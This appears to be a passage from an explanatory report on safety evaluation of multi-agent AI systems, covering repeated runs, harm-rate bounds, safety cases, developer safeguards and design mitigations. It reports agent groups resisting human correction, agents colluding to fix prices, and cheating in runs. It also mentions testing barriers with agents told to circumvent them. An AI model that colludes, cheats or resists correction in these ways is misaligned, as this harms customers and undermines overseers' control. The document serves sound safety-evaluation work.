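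A group of agents can do badly even when each agent does well alone. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist human correction even when each agent accepts it individually.

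A good average can also hide a few disastrous runs, as the average cheating rate did. The average may be enough for an insurer that covers thousands of separate deployments, but a hospital that runs the system once needs to know how likely a disastrous run is.

No number of clean runs can show that a harmful end state is unreachable. If each agent has a tiny chance of making a harmful choice, a series of such choices long enough to reach that state is always possible. A stronger argument would rely on something outside the agents' control, such as an account that has no permission to export customer data. The evaluator would then need to test that barrier directly, including with agents instructed to get around it.

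*Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that developers making a safety argument first show that each part of the system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then look for ways interactions between the parts could cause one. For a population of agents, developers can search for these interactions using deliberately chosen starting states and measured influence curves.

### Agreement between runs and safety

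Replicate runs may agree because they all reach the same bad outcome. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list when they had no direct channel. Repeated runs of such a market could agree perfectly while customers overpaid in every run.

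Agreement among runs doesn't lower the upper limit on the rate of an unseen harm. After 60 harmless runs, that limit is 4.9% whether the outcomes are identical or all different.

Divergence between runs can be harmless. If a coding team settles on one database design in 33 runs and another in 27, and both are secure, the difference mainly inconveniences whoever maintains the software. But since the team's choice evidently depends on chance, the evaluator has reason to look for a third, less acceptable design. The evaluator should therefore report the rate of harm separately from the spread between runs.

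### What official and developer documents ask for

Reid and colleagues wrote a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. They argue that testers should assemble the whole system as it will run in deployment and let the agents interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Testing should start with a few agents and a limited set of actions, and expand as the developer gains confidence. They also suggest introducing faults, such as corrupted messages or missing agents, to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse.

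Reid and colleagues note that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, and write that "repetitions are required to gather statistical evidence about the system". That passage doesn't specify how many runs are needed. They also describe a wide gap between simplified tests and real deployments, and call for new standards for testing multi-agent systems.

Anderson's lessons for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also from August 2026, address the more basic problem that developers publish few multi-agent tests of any kind. They do not mention repeated runs. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the safety documents that developers release with new models: a simulated vending-machine competition and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5's ability to work in groups. Anderson also warns against safety cases that rely on models having no consistent harmful goal, because many copies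 of a model could still become harmful together if they all respond badly to the same situation.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

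OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It sets out protections for three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. OpenAI also recreates recorded work from its coding tool, Codex, to measure how the model tends to behave. These recreations help with the problem of starting conditions because they use situations that arose in real work.

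According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also cites the scale of some research as a reason for stricter controls during research. It used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, a much larger set-up than it normally offers the public. A limit based on tests of small teams would be weak evidence about a group that size.

Of these recommendations, only the Australian one explicitly calls for repeated runs, and none specifies how many. But some developers already repeat their experiments many times. Anthropic ran its experiment on conflicting tasks 120 times per model and its group-decision experiment 400 times per model. If an outcome never appeared, the upper limit on its probability would be 2.5% after 120 runs and 0.75% after 400.

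### Design responses and their costs

A developer can reduce the influence of early accidents by having agents judge privately before they see what others chose. In the follow-the-leader song contest, "Broken Clock" wins about 34% of runs. This falls to 14% if the first 25 agents choose without seeing a count and later agents see the full count. With 100 private choices, it falls to 2%. The drawback is that agents who choose privately can't learn from each other. The less appealing end state also remains possible, so a large planted lead could still persist.

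Reid and colleagues suggest controls such as blind voting and a varied speaking order, but don't estimate how much either helps. Blind votes are less independent than they look if the agents use similar models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Blind voting could also fail completely in Anthropic's group-decision task, where the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option. Having each agent report its own facts before anyone recommends an option would probably help more.

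The evidence for having agents consider more options is more direct. When Hashemi and colleagues had agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, herding fell, but runs became only slightly more predictable. Each agent also had to read about 1,800 words of lyrics instead of 600. For a coding team, the equivalent might be building and testing three times as many designs, which could take far more work than the extra reading.

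Another approach is to check each run early and restart those that look likely to end in harm. Suppose 10% of runs would end in harm, and the check stops 80% of these and, by mistake, 5% of the others. If every stopped run restarts with fresh randomness and faces the same check, only 2.3% of completed runs end in harm, and the restarts add about 14% to the work done before the check. Stopping 80% of the harmful runs is hard because the developer has to know which early states lead to harm. If the check comes too late, agents may already have taken actions that nobody can undo.

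The restart point also matters. Reid and colleagues suggest returning to the last state known to be good, but in the replays by Luan and colleagues, failures recurred more often when agents resumed just before the failure than when they started again. A restart has to remove any shared files and messages that contain the early mistake, or the new run will inherit it. If the company plans to deploy the team with such a check, the 60 test runs should include the check, and the evaluator should report every run it stops.
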